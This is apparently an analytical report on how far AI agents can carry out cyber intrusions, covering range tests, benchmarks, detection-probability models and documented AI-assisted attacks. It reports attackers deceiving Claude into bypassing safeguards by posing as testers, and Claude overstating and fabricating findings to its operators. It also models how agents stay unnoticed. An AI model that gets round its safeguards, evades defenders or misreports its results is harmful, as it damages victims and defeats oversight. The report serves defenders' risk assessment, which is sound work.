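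Because of the router error, the models could reach protected internal services and domain controllers, the servers that check logins, from the start. AISI had meant them to begin outside and break into the externally facing machines first. AISI says this early access amounted to assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result is therefore strong evidence about what an agent can do once inside a network, but very weak evidence about whether it can get in.

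Specialists spent months securing a small network and experts reviewed it, but the error still left an opening that nobody intended. Most companies have larger networks and less time to check them, so they probably have more such openings. An agent that looks for unplanned weaknesses could exploit them.

Credential Guard isolates login secrets from the rest of Windows, so an intruder who takes over a machine can't simply read them. AISI turned it off, along with the wider Windows security feature it belongs to, because they ran badly on the range's nested virtual machines. Credential theft is a central stage of most intrusions, so a company with this protection on would presumably have been harder to attack, though the result does not show how much harder.

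Other caveats matter less for many companies. The patches were a few months old at publication, and plenty of companies are further behind. AISI says the goal was narrow, but an attacker who controls the research systems can usually read the research. However, the models did not have to identify valuable files or copy them out undetected.

The effect of leaving out cloud services is harder to judge, because they give attackers more ways in but also give defenders another place to spot an intruder. AISI notes that most organisations now use cloud identity providers and cloud security tools, so a network entirely on a company's own premises is unusual. Real users can also help either side, since they fall for deceptive messages but some report odd behaviour.

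Disabling the safeguards was reasonable for a test of capability, but it means the result doesn't apply to an ordinary OpenAI customer. AISI tested a pre-release version, and OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cyber requests. The result is more relevant to an attacker who gets past those safeguards or obtains an equally capable model without them.

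AISI also gives reasons why its results might be too low, and calls them "a floor, not a ceiling". A better agent framework, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could each improve them, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The results are a floor for the models' ability on this network, but not a minimum success rate against real companies, because several test conditions favoured the attacker.

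As of early December 2026, AISI had not published Zero Energy results for any other developer's models. It plans to test some, but until then nobody can use this range to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's or Google's.

### Irregular's scenarios and real products

AISI's ranges are single networks, so a result on one could depend on that network's quirks. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests models on different scenarios. To build a scenario, Irregular studies a real incident, works out what the attacker decided and why, and maps the possible routes as a tree of steps with their preconditions. It then builds a new network around that tree and keeps it private so models can't have seen it in training.

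The scenarios also include simulated employees and monitoring tools that react to the attacker's actions, both of which The Last Ones and Zero Energy lack. The employees respond to attempts to deceive them, and some are more security-conscious than others. Not every published test therefore takes place on an undefended network, although Irregular acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces real defenders and staff.

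Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on these scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. In a chain of 32 independent steps, a rise that large would require only a small improvement in the success rate per step, from 96% to 98.4%.

Irregular's results on short, single-skill tasks fit that explanation, except on evasion. Even GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on tasks that simulate attacks on a network and 85% on tasks that involve finding and exploiting flaws, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. On evasion, which had by far the most room for improvement, the two models scored 51% and 52%.

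GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of these 22 short tasks at least once. It always succeeded in the other two categories, so both unsolved tasks must involve evasion. With so few tasks, this is at most weak evidence for the suspicion that skill at staying hidden grows more slowly than skill at breaking in.

Irregular's third suite, FrontierCyber, tests a model on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware instead of a simulated company. Each challenge sets a security objective, and Irregular can verify whether the model achieved it. Irregular plants no weakness, so the model may have to discover a zero-day, a flaw the maker doesn't yet know about. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

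| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for these models. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Astra's failure on every Elite challenge is evidence of a limit. But the lower tiers don't provide a sound basis for estimating how soon a model will solve an Elite challenge, because performance didn't consistently fall as the labeled difficulty rose.

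GPT-6 Astra's discoveries include a flaw in a widely used open-source database system. The flaw was present in the latest release at the time, and an attacker with network access to a vulnerable server could use it to run commands there and access its data. The model also found a flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a layer that confines malicious code. A real attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Irregular is reporting all the flaws to the organisations responsible for the software.

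AISI's range results and Irregular's product results can look contradictory because the two testers use "hardened" for different things. AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra took over a hardened network in every completed run, while Irregular found that the same model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI's network, Zero Energy, was well designed but lacked Credential Guard and had a faulty router, and an attacker needs only one usable route through a whole network. A single product with all its protections on may offer no such route. A security leader who hears that a model can or can't defeat "hardened" targets should ask which protections were on.

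### What no published range tests

The Last Ones and Zero Energy both began, in effect, with the attacker inside the network. So did Cooling Tower, since AISI's earlier ranges assume that the attacker already has access. FrontierCyber tests flaws that could provide a way in, but not what happens afterwards. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version of Zero Energy, with one test starting outside the network and another from a foothold inside it.

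The tests also lack human defenders. In April 2026 AISI said it intended to build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has automated protection but no response team, so it cannot show whether an agent would change its approach after losing an account, or even realise that defenders had found it. Thesis9 notes that the test also leaves open whether the models could keep their access or do real damage on a live network.

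The biggest thing these tests leave out is the length of a real intrusion. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted less than two days, whereas the second intruder at OPM stayed for 343 days. Over several weeks, staff change their passwords and administrators replace machines, so an intruder has to notice when it has lost access and find another way back in. An agent on a range gains nothing by waiting, but a real intruder has to leave things alone for long periods because each unnecessary action gives someone another chance to spot it.

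A campaign of several weeks would also strain the agent's memory, because its log might go through many more rounds of context compaction than in a 15-hour run. Irregular says its tools for measuring how errors build up over long runs are still coarse.

None of this is evidence that agents can't stay hidden for weeks. The closest published measurement may be Irregular's evasion score of 52%, which comes from short tasks.

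## Estimating whether a whole campaign would succeed against a defended network

A security leader can roughly estimate an agent's chance of success by multiplying the chance that it completes every step by the chance that nobody stops it first. No published test measures both for a real company, but the calculation shows which assumptions matter most. For example, an agent might finish a 300-action intrusion 92% of the time when nobody is defending. If each action carries a 1% chance that defenders catch and stop the agent, it succeeds about one time in 20. If that chance is 0.1%, it succeeds about two times in three.

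### Completing every step

In the earlier 32-step example, an agent that got each step right 95% of the time finished 19% of the time. If the agent can retry each failed step once, both tries at a step fail 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so its chance of finishing rises to 0.9975³², or 92%.

More generally, if each of n independent steps succeeds first time with probability p, and the agent recovers from a failed step with probability r, it finishes with probability (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ. For 32 steps, that gives:

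| Steps right first time | No recovery | Recovers from 50% of failures | From 80% | From 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 3% | 19% | 52% | 85% |
| 95% | 19% | 44% | 72% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 85% | 94% | 98% |

An agent that gets 90% of steps right but recovers from nearly all its failures finishes a campaign more often than one that gets 99% right and never recovers. High accuracy on single tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent would complete a campaign, unless the testers also report how it handles failure.

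The 92% figure is optimistic because it assumes that the second try is as likely to work as the first. METR found that models tend to pass or fail a given task consistently, so repeating the same approach probably achieves little. The agent also has to notice that the step failed. If a retry works 95% of the time but the agent notices only half of its failures, its chance of finishing drops from 92% to 43%.

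### Staying unnoticed

If defenders notice each action with probability d, independently of the others, the agent gets through m actions unnoticed with probability (1 − d)ᵐ. A single step can take many actions, so a 32-step intrusion might involve 300 of them.

| Chance of noticing each action | Unnoticed after 100 actions | After 300 | After 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |
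| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

If each action has a chance d of being detected, an intruder's chance of staying unnoticed falls to half after about 0.7/d actions, which is 70 actions when d is 1% and 700 when it is 0.1%. In this model only actions carry risk, so an intruder can stay for a long time by doing very little. At 0.1%, an intruder who took two actions a day would have about an even chance of lasting 343 days, which is how long the second intruder stayed at OPM.

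Retries help an agent finish but also make it easier to notice, especially because a failed login tends to attract more attention than a successful one. Suppose defenders notice 0.1% of ordinary actions and 5% of failed ones. An agent that takes 300 ordinary actions would then stay unnoticed 74% of the time. Adding ten failed actions lowers that to 44%, and adding forty lowers it to just under 10%.

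Defenders also don't act on everything they notice. If they stop the intruder after only one in ten of the actions they notice, the chance that any one action gets the intruder stopped is a tenth of d. For a company whose tools flag 1% of actions, that chance is 0.1%, which raises the agent's chance of getting through 300 actions from 5% to 74%. Following up every alert would protect this company as much as a tenfold improvement in its detection tools.

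### What repeated attempts cost

A low success rate protects a company less if attempts are cheap. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve of Zero Energy cost $168, although Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. If one run in 20 at that cost succeeded against defended companies, the average cost per success would be $168 × 20 = $3,360. At one in 100, it would be $16,800, which is still small compared with the value of many companies' designs.

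These figures are rough. They use a median where the calculation requires a mean. Failed runs could cost less than successful ones if defenders cut them short, or more if the agent keeps going until its budget runs out. The attacker also has to pay for initial access, infrastructure and any staff, and needs a capable model without working safeguards.

Twenty attempts with a 5% chance of success each give a 64% chance of at least one success. Forty-five attempts, which cost $7,560 in total, give a 90% chance. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is more plausible when each targets a different company than when all target the same one, because defenders who notice a failed attempt can close the route it used. Cheap attempts therefore benefit a criminal who will accept any victim more than a spy who wants one company's files.

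### Testing the estimate against an active defender

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders in 20 runs. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five known state-linked hacking groups. The defender was either the same model or a smaller one from Alias Robotics, which employs most of the researchers. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

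The researchers used two networks. One imitated a technology company and had about 20 machines, some still with default passwords. The other was a military exercise network with about 15 machines belonging to two organisations and firewalls between its segments. The attacker succeeded in all ten runs on the company network and none of the ten on the military one.

The overall success rate of 50% is an average of very different results on the two networks. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of success, the probability of exactly this split would have been about one in a million. Features of the network affected many steps at once, so the steps were far from independent. Preset passwords repeatedly helped the attacker on the company network, while segmentation blocked nearly everything it tried on the military one.

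Two runs make the split slightly less clear. In one on the company network, the researchers count a win for the attacker, though it got no further than two firewalls. In one on the military network, they count a win for the defender, though the attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended.

The military network may also simply take longer to break into. In the same group's earlier work, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours in total to take it over, and 4 hours to take over the company network. The researchers say longer sessions would not have changed the outcome, because the attackers had run out of routes and were repeating scans. That may be true of Claude Opus 4.6, but newer models might find other routes. The Astra models solved Zero Energy, which is also divided into separate parts, though the router error helped them.

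Noticing the attacker early made little difference. Defenders who noticed took between 8 minutes and about two hours to do so, and the one that noticed fastest went on to suffer the worst loss, 12 machines including its own. The defender never noticed the attacker in three runs according to the paper's text, or four according to its table. In one of these, the attacker controlled the whole company network within 84 minutes.

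According to Balassone and colleagues, the most effective defensive action was changing the preset passwords on security tools before the attack. In 8 of the 10 runs on the company network, the attacker used such passwords to take over the defenders' software for managing machines. The attacker's commands then looked like ordinary administration, so the defenders probably had almost no chance of noticing any given one.

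Detection is also correlated from one action to the next. In one run on the military network, the attacker made more than 80,000 password guesses and the defender never noticed. If the defender had even a 0.1% independent chance of noticing each guess, missing all of them would be practically impossible. A defender without a working alert for some kind of action will probably miss it every time.

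Averages across companies are misleading for the same reason. Suppose half of all companies notice 1% of an agent's actions and the other half notice none. The average rate is 0.5%, which implies that the agent gets through 300 actions unnoticed 22% of the time. The true figure is 52%, because half the companies never notice the agent. An attacker who tries many companies will have most of their successes at the poorly monitored ones.

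### AgentCyberRange

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI systems on a wider variety of networks. The benchmark, released in June 2026, has two parts. In the first, agents try to find and exploit 110 flaws of the kind that can provide initial access, in 15 real web applications. In the second, they start with an entry point to each of eight simulated company networks and try to take over as much as they can. The networks have 156 internal machines in total, of which 113 are decoys that lead nowhere.

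Several of the networks have antivirus software, some machines restart periodically to test whether the agent can keep its access, and in selected networks an AI defender reacts to signs such as repeated failed logins. Each AI system made three attempts at every task. The table shows the results when the researchers gave no hints.

| Model and agent framework | Web flaws, average attempt | Internal networks, average attempt | Internal networks, any of three attempts |
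| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 16.1% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 14.5% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max, Qwen Code | 12.4% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 8.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 8.2% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6, Kimi Code | 3.0% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

GPT-5.5's 31.7% is an average score across very different networks, and it doesn't measure the chance of completing a campaign. The scoring gives credit for each compromised machine, so an agent can score well without reaching the end of a route. The best agents took over nearly everything on some networks but got no further than the entry point on others.

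The last two columns show how much repeated attempts help. GPT-5.5 succeeded 31.7% of the time with one attempt and 43.9% of the time with three. The three-attempt figure would have been 68% if every attempt had an independent 31.7% chance on every target, and 31.7% if GPT-5.5 always succeeded or failed on the same targets. The actual result is closer to the second case, but a new attempt still sometimes helped. In one run GPT-5.5 attacked a server with a ready-made tool and failed, and in another it wrote its own exploit and got in.

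In the web results, success fell as the path to a flaw got longer. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. That is equivalent to its success rate falling by about a quarter with each extra interaction. Telling the systems which pages had flaws raised their scores by up to 22 percentage points, so finding the right page was much of the difficulty.

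On the internal networks, even detailed hints about the weaknesses raised GPT-5.5's score to only 46.3%. In one typical failure, the route led through a company's internal wiki, which held a login for the code repository. An intruder could then use the code to find a flaw in another application. Agents broke into the wiki but did not search it systematically, so they missed the later steps. None of the six systems solved this task without hints, and neither did PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing. Agents also spent many steps on machines with no weakness, whereas Liu and colleagues say an experienced tester would have set priorities.

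Antivirus software slowed the agents only briefly, because when it removed a back door, they could alter it and quickly regain access. But they repeatedly set off honeypots (decoy systems meant to expose intruders) and left warnings in the logs. The researchers describe these signals but don't give a detection rate per action, so the results don't provide a value for d. They do suggest that an agent can be good at getting past blocking software and still be easy for an attentive SOC to spot.

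The scores probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve. Each task had a limit of two hours and, on the internal networks, 500 steps. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run, but its fastest solve took more than five hours, so it would have failed every run under a two-hour limit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs from its score. The benchmark doesn't cover deceptive messages, cloud accounts or Windows domains like the one Zero Energy simulates.

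### How well agents supervise their own campaigns

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no reports of a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. People still chose the strategy, divided operations into manageable tasks and stepped in when the AI made errors. The report attributed this to AI systems issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of the operation and recovering poorly from errors.

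Other research from the first half of the year found similar problems. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), agents tended to solve a security exercise on the first try or not at all, because they rarely debugged their work or changed strategy. In the chain calculation, this puts r close to zero. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) tested agents on lateral movement and found that they repeated work as runs got longer and sometimes moved on after inconclusive evidence. If an agent wrongly believes that step 4 worked, the error may not show up until step 20, and retrying step 20 won't fix it.

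The same agents could carry out a full attack chain when the researchers gave them well-specified tasks and a structured memory. This suggests that a person or a well-designed agent framework can make up for some of a model's weaknesses in supervising itself.

Later results have made much of this out of date. As of December 2026, some AI agents can carry out long chains of steps. AISI found that both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but AISI's range tested some of the three failures better than others.

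| Failure | What Zero Energy showed | Still untested for these models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor recovery from errors | Overtaken for technical errors: the models repaired their own tools and ran experiments to find a way through | Recovery after a security team removes an account or isolates a machine |
| Losing track of the operation | Overtaken for runs of up to about two days | Campaigns of weeks on a network that keeps changing |
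| Irrelevant commands | Unclear: a model can succeed every time and still waste many commands | Whether it can act sparingly enough to stay unnoticed |

Supervising a campaign also includes knowing when to stop, and the evidence on this is poor. A login might stop working because of a routine password change, in which case the agent should look for another way in, or because a defender has found the intruder, in which case it should probably go quiet. An agent gains little in the tests by telling the two apart.

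In Balassone and colleagues' runs, attackers guessed passwords thousands of times and made no attempt to disguise their traffic or erase their traces, even when imitating groups known for stealth. The researchers had not yet tried instructions or tools designed for stealth, so the attackers' behavior may partly reflect what they were asked to do. The result also comes from Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished The Last Ones, and newer models may behave differently.

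### Finding the numbers for one network

Because networks differ so much, a company learns more from testing a copy of its own systems than from any published average. AISI staff did something similar, spending two weeks using several leading models to look for configuration errors in a non-live copy of its research platform. They found and fixed several real problems. A company could go further and have an authorised agent attempt a whole intrusion on such a copy, with the usual monitoring running and without warning the analysts.

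One test won't produce a precise value for d. Suppose the agent takes 300 actions and the SOC notices three. The best estimate of d is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the chance of getting through another 300 actions unnoticed could be anywhere from nearly zero to 54%. Even that range assumes the actions are independent, and a real attacker might use methods that the test did not include.

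The list of what the SOC missed is more useful than the rate. If the SOC noticed the failed logins but none of the commands sent through the company's management software, the company knows which alert to build and can rerun the test to check that it works. The testers should also record how long each response took and whether it removed the agent's access.

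## Judging how much of a reported attack the AI carried out

In the best-documented attacks known by early December 2026, AI agents did most of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and usually made the big decisions. The number of decisions left to people limits how many campaigns attackers can run at once, so it is more useful to a security leader than the word "autonomous" or the single percentage that headlines tend to use.

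### How to read an incident report

Most of what a report can establish comes out in five steps:

1. For each stage of the intrusion, write down who chose the action and who carried it out. An agent that types every command may still be following a person's plan. Include the choice of target, which comes before the first stage.
2. Look for the longest stretch in which the agent worked without a human decision. The length of the whole campaign is a poor substitute, since it may include long pauses and many instructions.
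3. Check what evidence outsiders can examine. Attackers' chat logs can show who gave which instruction. Indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints an attacker used, let other companies search for the same attacker on their own networks. Readers have to take an investigator's summary on trust.
4. Ask who published the report and what they gain from it.
5. Separate what the attackers tried, what they reached and what the victim lost.

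The reader should leave the entry for who picked the victims blank if a report calls an attack autonomous but doesn't mention this, rather than assume the AI picked them.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. Anthropic noticed the group in mid-September 2025 because the attackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, inside a framework they had built. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means about five, the attackers breached roughly one target in six, though they may have had other successes that Anthropic couldn't confirm.

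The report has enough detail to fill in every stage:

| Stage | Who chose | Who acted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of targets | Humans | Humans |
| Reconnaissance | Claude, within each target | Claude |
| Initial access | Claude picked the weakness; a human approved the attack | Claude |
| Persistence | Claude, in an example where it added a hidden account | Claude |
| Credential theft | Claude, once humans had authorised it | Claude |
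| Lateral movement | Claude picked the route; humans authorised the use of stolen credentials | Claude |
| Theft | Claude ranked the data; a human approved the final selection | Claude |

The AI carried out nearly every action, but humans could have stopped the operation at several points, including before the first break-in and before the attackers used stolen credentials. The last approval, of the final targets, may have given the operator less control than it suggests. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude downloaded the results before that approval, so the operator may have been deciding what to keep.

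Anthropic gives two examples of Claude working for hours at a time. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours taking data from a database, while the human spent five to twenty minutes. Claude also kept notes across sessions that spanned several days, so operators could resume a campaign without reconstructing what had happened. This is evidence of good record-keeping, but it doesn't mean Claude ran for days without instructions.

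These times give a rough idea of how many agents each of the attackers' operators could handle. An operator who spends ten minutes on each run could in principle keep 24 agents running if the runs last four hours, or six if they last one hour.

False results would further reduce the number of agents one operator can keep up with. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. If checking took an extra hour for each four-hour run, an operator could keep up with only three agents instead of 24. Newer models may be more honest about their results, but cyber range tests are weak evidence of this because they measure success by something testers can verify, such as a recovered password.

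Anthropic says Claude extracted credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data, and searched one technology company's systems for proprietary information. The harm is hard to judge because Anthropic names no victims and gives no amounts. Anthropic also found signs that the attackers had passed their access to other teams for longer operations, so much of the damage may have happened after the activity it saw.

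### The dispute over GTG-1002

Anthropic's report contains no indicators of compromise, so other companies can't use it to search their logs for the group, and outside researchers can't use it to check Anthropic's account. By contrast, when others published a detailed report with indicators on break-ins at Mexican government bodies, the security company Trend Micro could use the indicators to confirm that the report described a group it was tracking. According to leaked conversations, that group compromised six of these bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026 with an AI agent's help.

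Published indicators, such as a list of addresses, could have let a second company confirm that the GTG-1002 campaign took place as Anthropic describes, even if they would not have stopped the next campaign. They may have been of limited use for defence, since Irregular argues that the target would have seen commands and scans like those a busy engineer might run on any day. Anthropic says it informed the affected organisations and shared information with authorities and industry partners, so some outsiders may have seen more evidence than the public has, but this does not make up for the missing confirmation.

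Sceptics also pointed to the attackers' ordinary tools. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that independent analysts considered the tools unsophisticated and largely open-source, and saw only the orchestration and volume as new. Anthropic agrees about the tools but finds this more worrying, because other groups could put together the same set. The ordinary tools are a good reason to doubt that the AI invented new kinds of attack, which Anthropic didn't claim, but a weak reason to doubt that it ran most of the campaign.

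Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in August 2026 that the AI campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They concluded that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". That conclusion still fits the incidents described here, but Irregular's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in current products, suggest that it could soon stop being true.

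The third objection concerns the 80–90% figure. Anthropic says the AI executed that share of "tactical work" and puts the human share at 10–20% of "total effort". These are different quantities, and the report does not define a unit for either. The answer depends heavily on what one counts:

- Counted in running time, humans contributed between 1% and 14% in Anthropic's two timed examples.
- Counted in commands, they contributed almost nothing.
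- Counted in approvals to move to a riskier stage, they contributed everything.
- If the work of building the framework counts too, the human share rises by an unknown amount.

Some of the automation came from the attackers' own software. By Anthropic's account, the framework kept track of the attack's state, managed the move between phases and combined results from different sessions. An ordinary program can do much of that, so the 80–90% may not all reflect decisions by Claude.

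Anthropic inferred the AI's share of the work from the operation's tempo, request volume and patterns of activity. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, at several per second. No person can type that fast, so the rate is strong evidence of automation. It is weaker evidence about who made the decisions, because a script can send requests just as quickly. The peak may also have been short, since 5,000 requests at two per second take about 42 minutes.

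Anthropic's supporters can fairly reply that the exact share matters little, because even if the AI had done only half the work, a state-backed group would still have let an agent attack real organisations for hours with a few minutes of supervision. But the figure does harm when people base recommendations on it. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* argues that if attackers use agents for 90% of an attack, SOCs must use agents for 90% of their triage, investigation and response. Palo Alto Networks sells automated security products, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The conclusion also doesn't follow, because how much a defender should automate depends on how much harm the automation's mistakes would do, which can't be inferred from the attacker's share.

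Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, because a report that an AI did the work of a whole team of hackers also advertises the AI. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some AI developers' announcements about dangerous models, especially in cybersecurity, amount to spreading "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt". But Anthropic also disclosed that attackers fooled its model by posing as legitimate security testers and that the model made things up, which a company writing only to impress customers would have had little reason to include. The most defensible reading is that the campaign took place, that Claude did most of the hands-on work between human approvals, and that the 80–90% figure can't be meaningfully compared with percentages from other incidents.

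### The August 2026 report on Taiwan

In August 2026 Dream, an Israeli AI company, published research on a four-day intrusion into an Asian government. Dream won't name the victim, but a source told the Financial Times it was Taiwan, according to Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*. Taiwan's digital ministry then said hackers abroad had used AI agents against Taiwanese government agencies in July, as Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reported.

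Dream's evidence is unusually direct because it recovered the attackers' working files. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT reports that 1,395 files documented 12 waves of attacks, with up to eight sub-agents running at once. Among the agents with supervisory jobs, one checked whether another agent's findings were real, and one looked for new techniques when the first approach failed. In GTG-1002, people had to at least check the findings.

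The files also show the agents choosing their own steps. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, they started with login information that the government's portal exposes to anyone and used it to find 21 connected systems. They then followed a link to public documentation of the government's shared login service, a step Dream describes as a fully autonomous decision. But a human operator had assembled the framework from two open-source agent projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw.

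Accounts disagree about how much else people did. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) calls the attack fully autonomous in its headline. ChinaTechNews' *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) quotes the ministry describing "a hybrid approach" that combined conventional operations with AI agents.

Both descriptions could be honest, since Dream and the ministry saw different parts of the attack. Dream had the agents' workspace, which might not show what a person did with other tools. The ministry had its own systems, where a person's commands can look the same as an agent's. Until someone publishes a timeline that combines the two, "fully autonomous" plausibly describes much of the attack, but it hasn't been shown to describe all of it.

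Dream says the attackers cracked 85 accounts and took at least 2,564 personnel records. Dream had evidence beyond the agents' own notes, which matters because agents sometimes report successes that never happened. Security Affairs reports that the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, while the operation's internal messages were in Simplified Chinese.

It is less clear what happened outside the government. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, writes that the operation "moved into" a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, whereas Exploring ChatGPT refers to expanded reconnaissance. An energy company needs to know which is right, because it would have to treat an intrusion as an emergency but is scanned routinely.

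Both sides have something to gain here too. Dream's chief strategy officer called the level of autonomy unprecedented and said every government should assume that it is already compromised, but Dream is a security company and benefits when governments worry about attacks. The ministry had an incentive to play the incident down. It said that the affected agencies had successfully "handled" it, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), but that doesn't rule out the loss of thousands of records.

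### Google's six-hour case and Unit 42's campaigns

Google's threat-intelligence team reported a faster operation, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). A criminal group reportedly used a framework of several agents to steal thousands of credentials within six hours. Two thousand credentials in that time would average about one every 11 seconds.

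That speed is a problem for defenders, but it is weak evidence of long-horizon ability. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, called the operation a "mass exploitation campaign", which can consist of one short intrusion repeated against many victims. The harm depends on how many of the stolen credentials still worked and whether their owners changed them before anyone used them.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, gives the clearest account of how people and AI agents divided the work. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which agents used standard tools to break into several kinds of system and left distinctive traces. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Unit 42 tracked more than ten of these campaigns between July and September 2026. In each, people gained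 initial access through a vulnerable web application, then handed over to an agent. People set the objective and made strategic choices, such as telling the agent to go after a payment system. The agent did the reconnaissance, stole credentials, gained higher privileges and moved through the network.

The agents could recover from failure. In one campaign, an agent tried five ways to gain higher privileges after earlier attempts failed. At a US hospitality and gaming company, an agent found another way to get cloud credentials when the first was blocked, then looked for payment and financial data. Faisal says this was apparently scouting for a later attack, so the harm up to that point was mostly that the company had lost control of its systems.

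The longest campaign that Faisal mentions lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds when an agent was. At 1.4 seconds each, 8,000 commands take about three hours. Real runs include some much longer gaps, but the agent may still have been idle for most of the 12 days. In another campaign, the AI was active for only 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands.

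A case that Unit 42 described earlier in 2026 comes closer to documenting unattended work. The attacker used Hermes Agent with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Unit 42 recovered the record of a session from 7 May but could not recover any operator instructions after the initial task. The agent may have worked alone, or later instructions may not have survived. The campaign as a whole mixed autonomous and manual techniques, according to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI enabled autonomous hacking campaign*. It had more than 460 targets, and Unit 42 could confirm only three successes.

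Unit 42 is still adding cases. On 12 November it published *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026).

### The cases side by side

The table leaves out break-ins by AI models that were undergoing tests, because no attacker directed those.

| Case | Autonomy | Duration | Evidence | Reported harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Agent acted; humans chose targets and approved major steps | Hours between approvals; sessions over several days | Anthropic's account, without indicators | A handful of intrusions; amount of data not published |
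| Mexico, December 2025 to January 2026 | Agent supported the whole attack | Nine days | Leaked conversations, indicators, a match by a second company | Six government bodies compromised; data stolen in some cases |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Agents chose routes and checked each other; the human role is disputed | Four days | Attackers' own files; the ministry confirms the use of agents | 85 accounts and at least 2,564 personnel records, according to Dream |
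| Google's criminal case, reported September 2026 | Described as autonomous | Under six hours | Google's account | Thousands of credentials |
| Unit 42's campaigns, July to September 2026 | Humans got in and set objectives; agents did most of the rest | Two days and 12 days in two examples | Command timings and notes left in scripts | Control of systems in several sectors |

The Taiwan case is the best candidate for an AI that ran a whole campaign. The others fit the middle level of autonomy, where an agent acts between human decisions. No agent in these cases is documented as keeping its access for months, as the second intruder at OPM did. The GTG-1002 attackers may have wanted long-term access, but they apparently gave that job to other teams.

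### Biases in the record

Investigators can only report the attacks they find, and noisy attacks are easier to find. Suppose attackers run 100 AI campaigns, 80 noisy and 20 quiet. If defenders discover half of the noisy ones but only 5% of the quiet ones, the record will contain 40 noisy campaigns and one quiet one. Readers would conclude that 98% of AI campaigns are noisy, when the true figure is 80%.

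Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered AI attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect. That may have been true of the models available then, but the incident record can't show whether it is true of current models.

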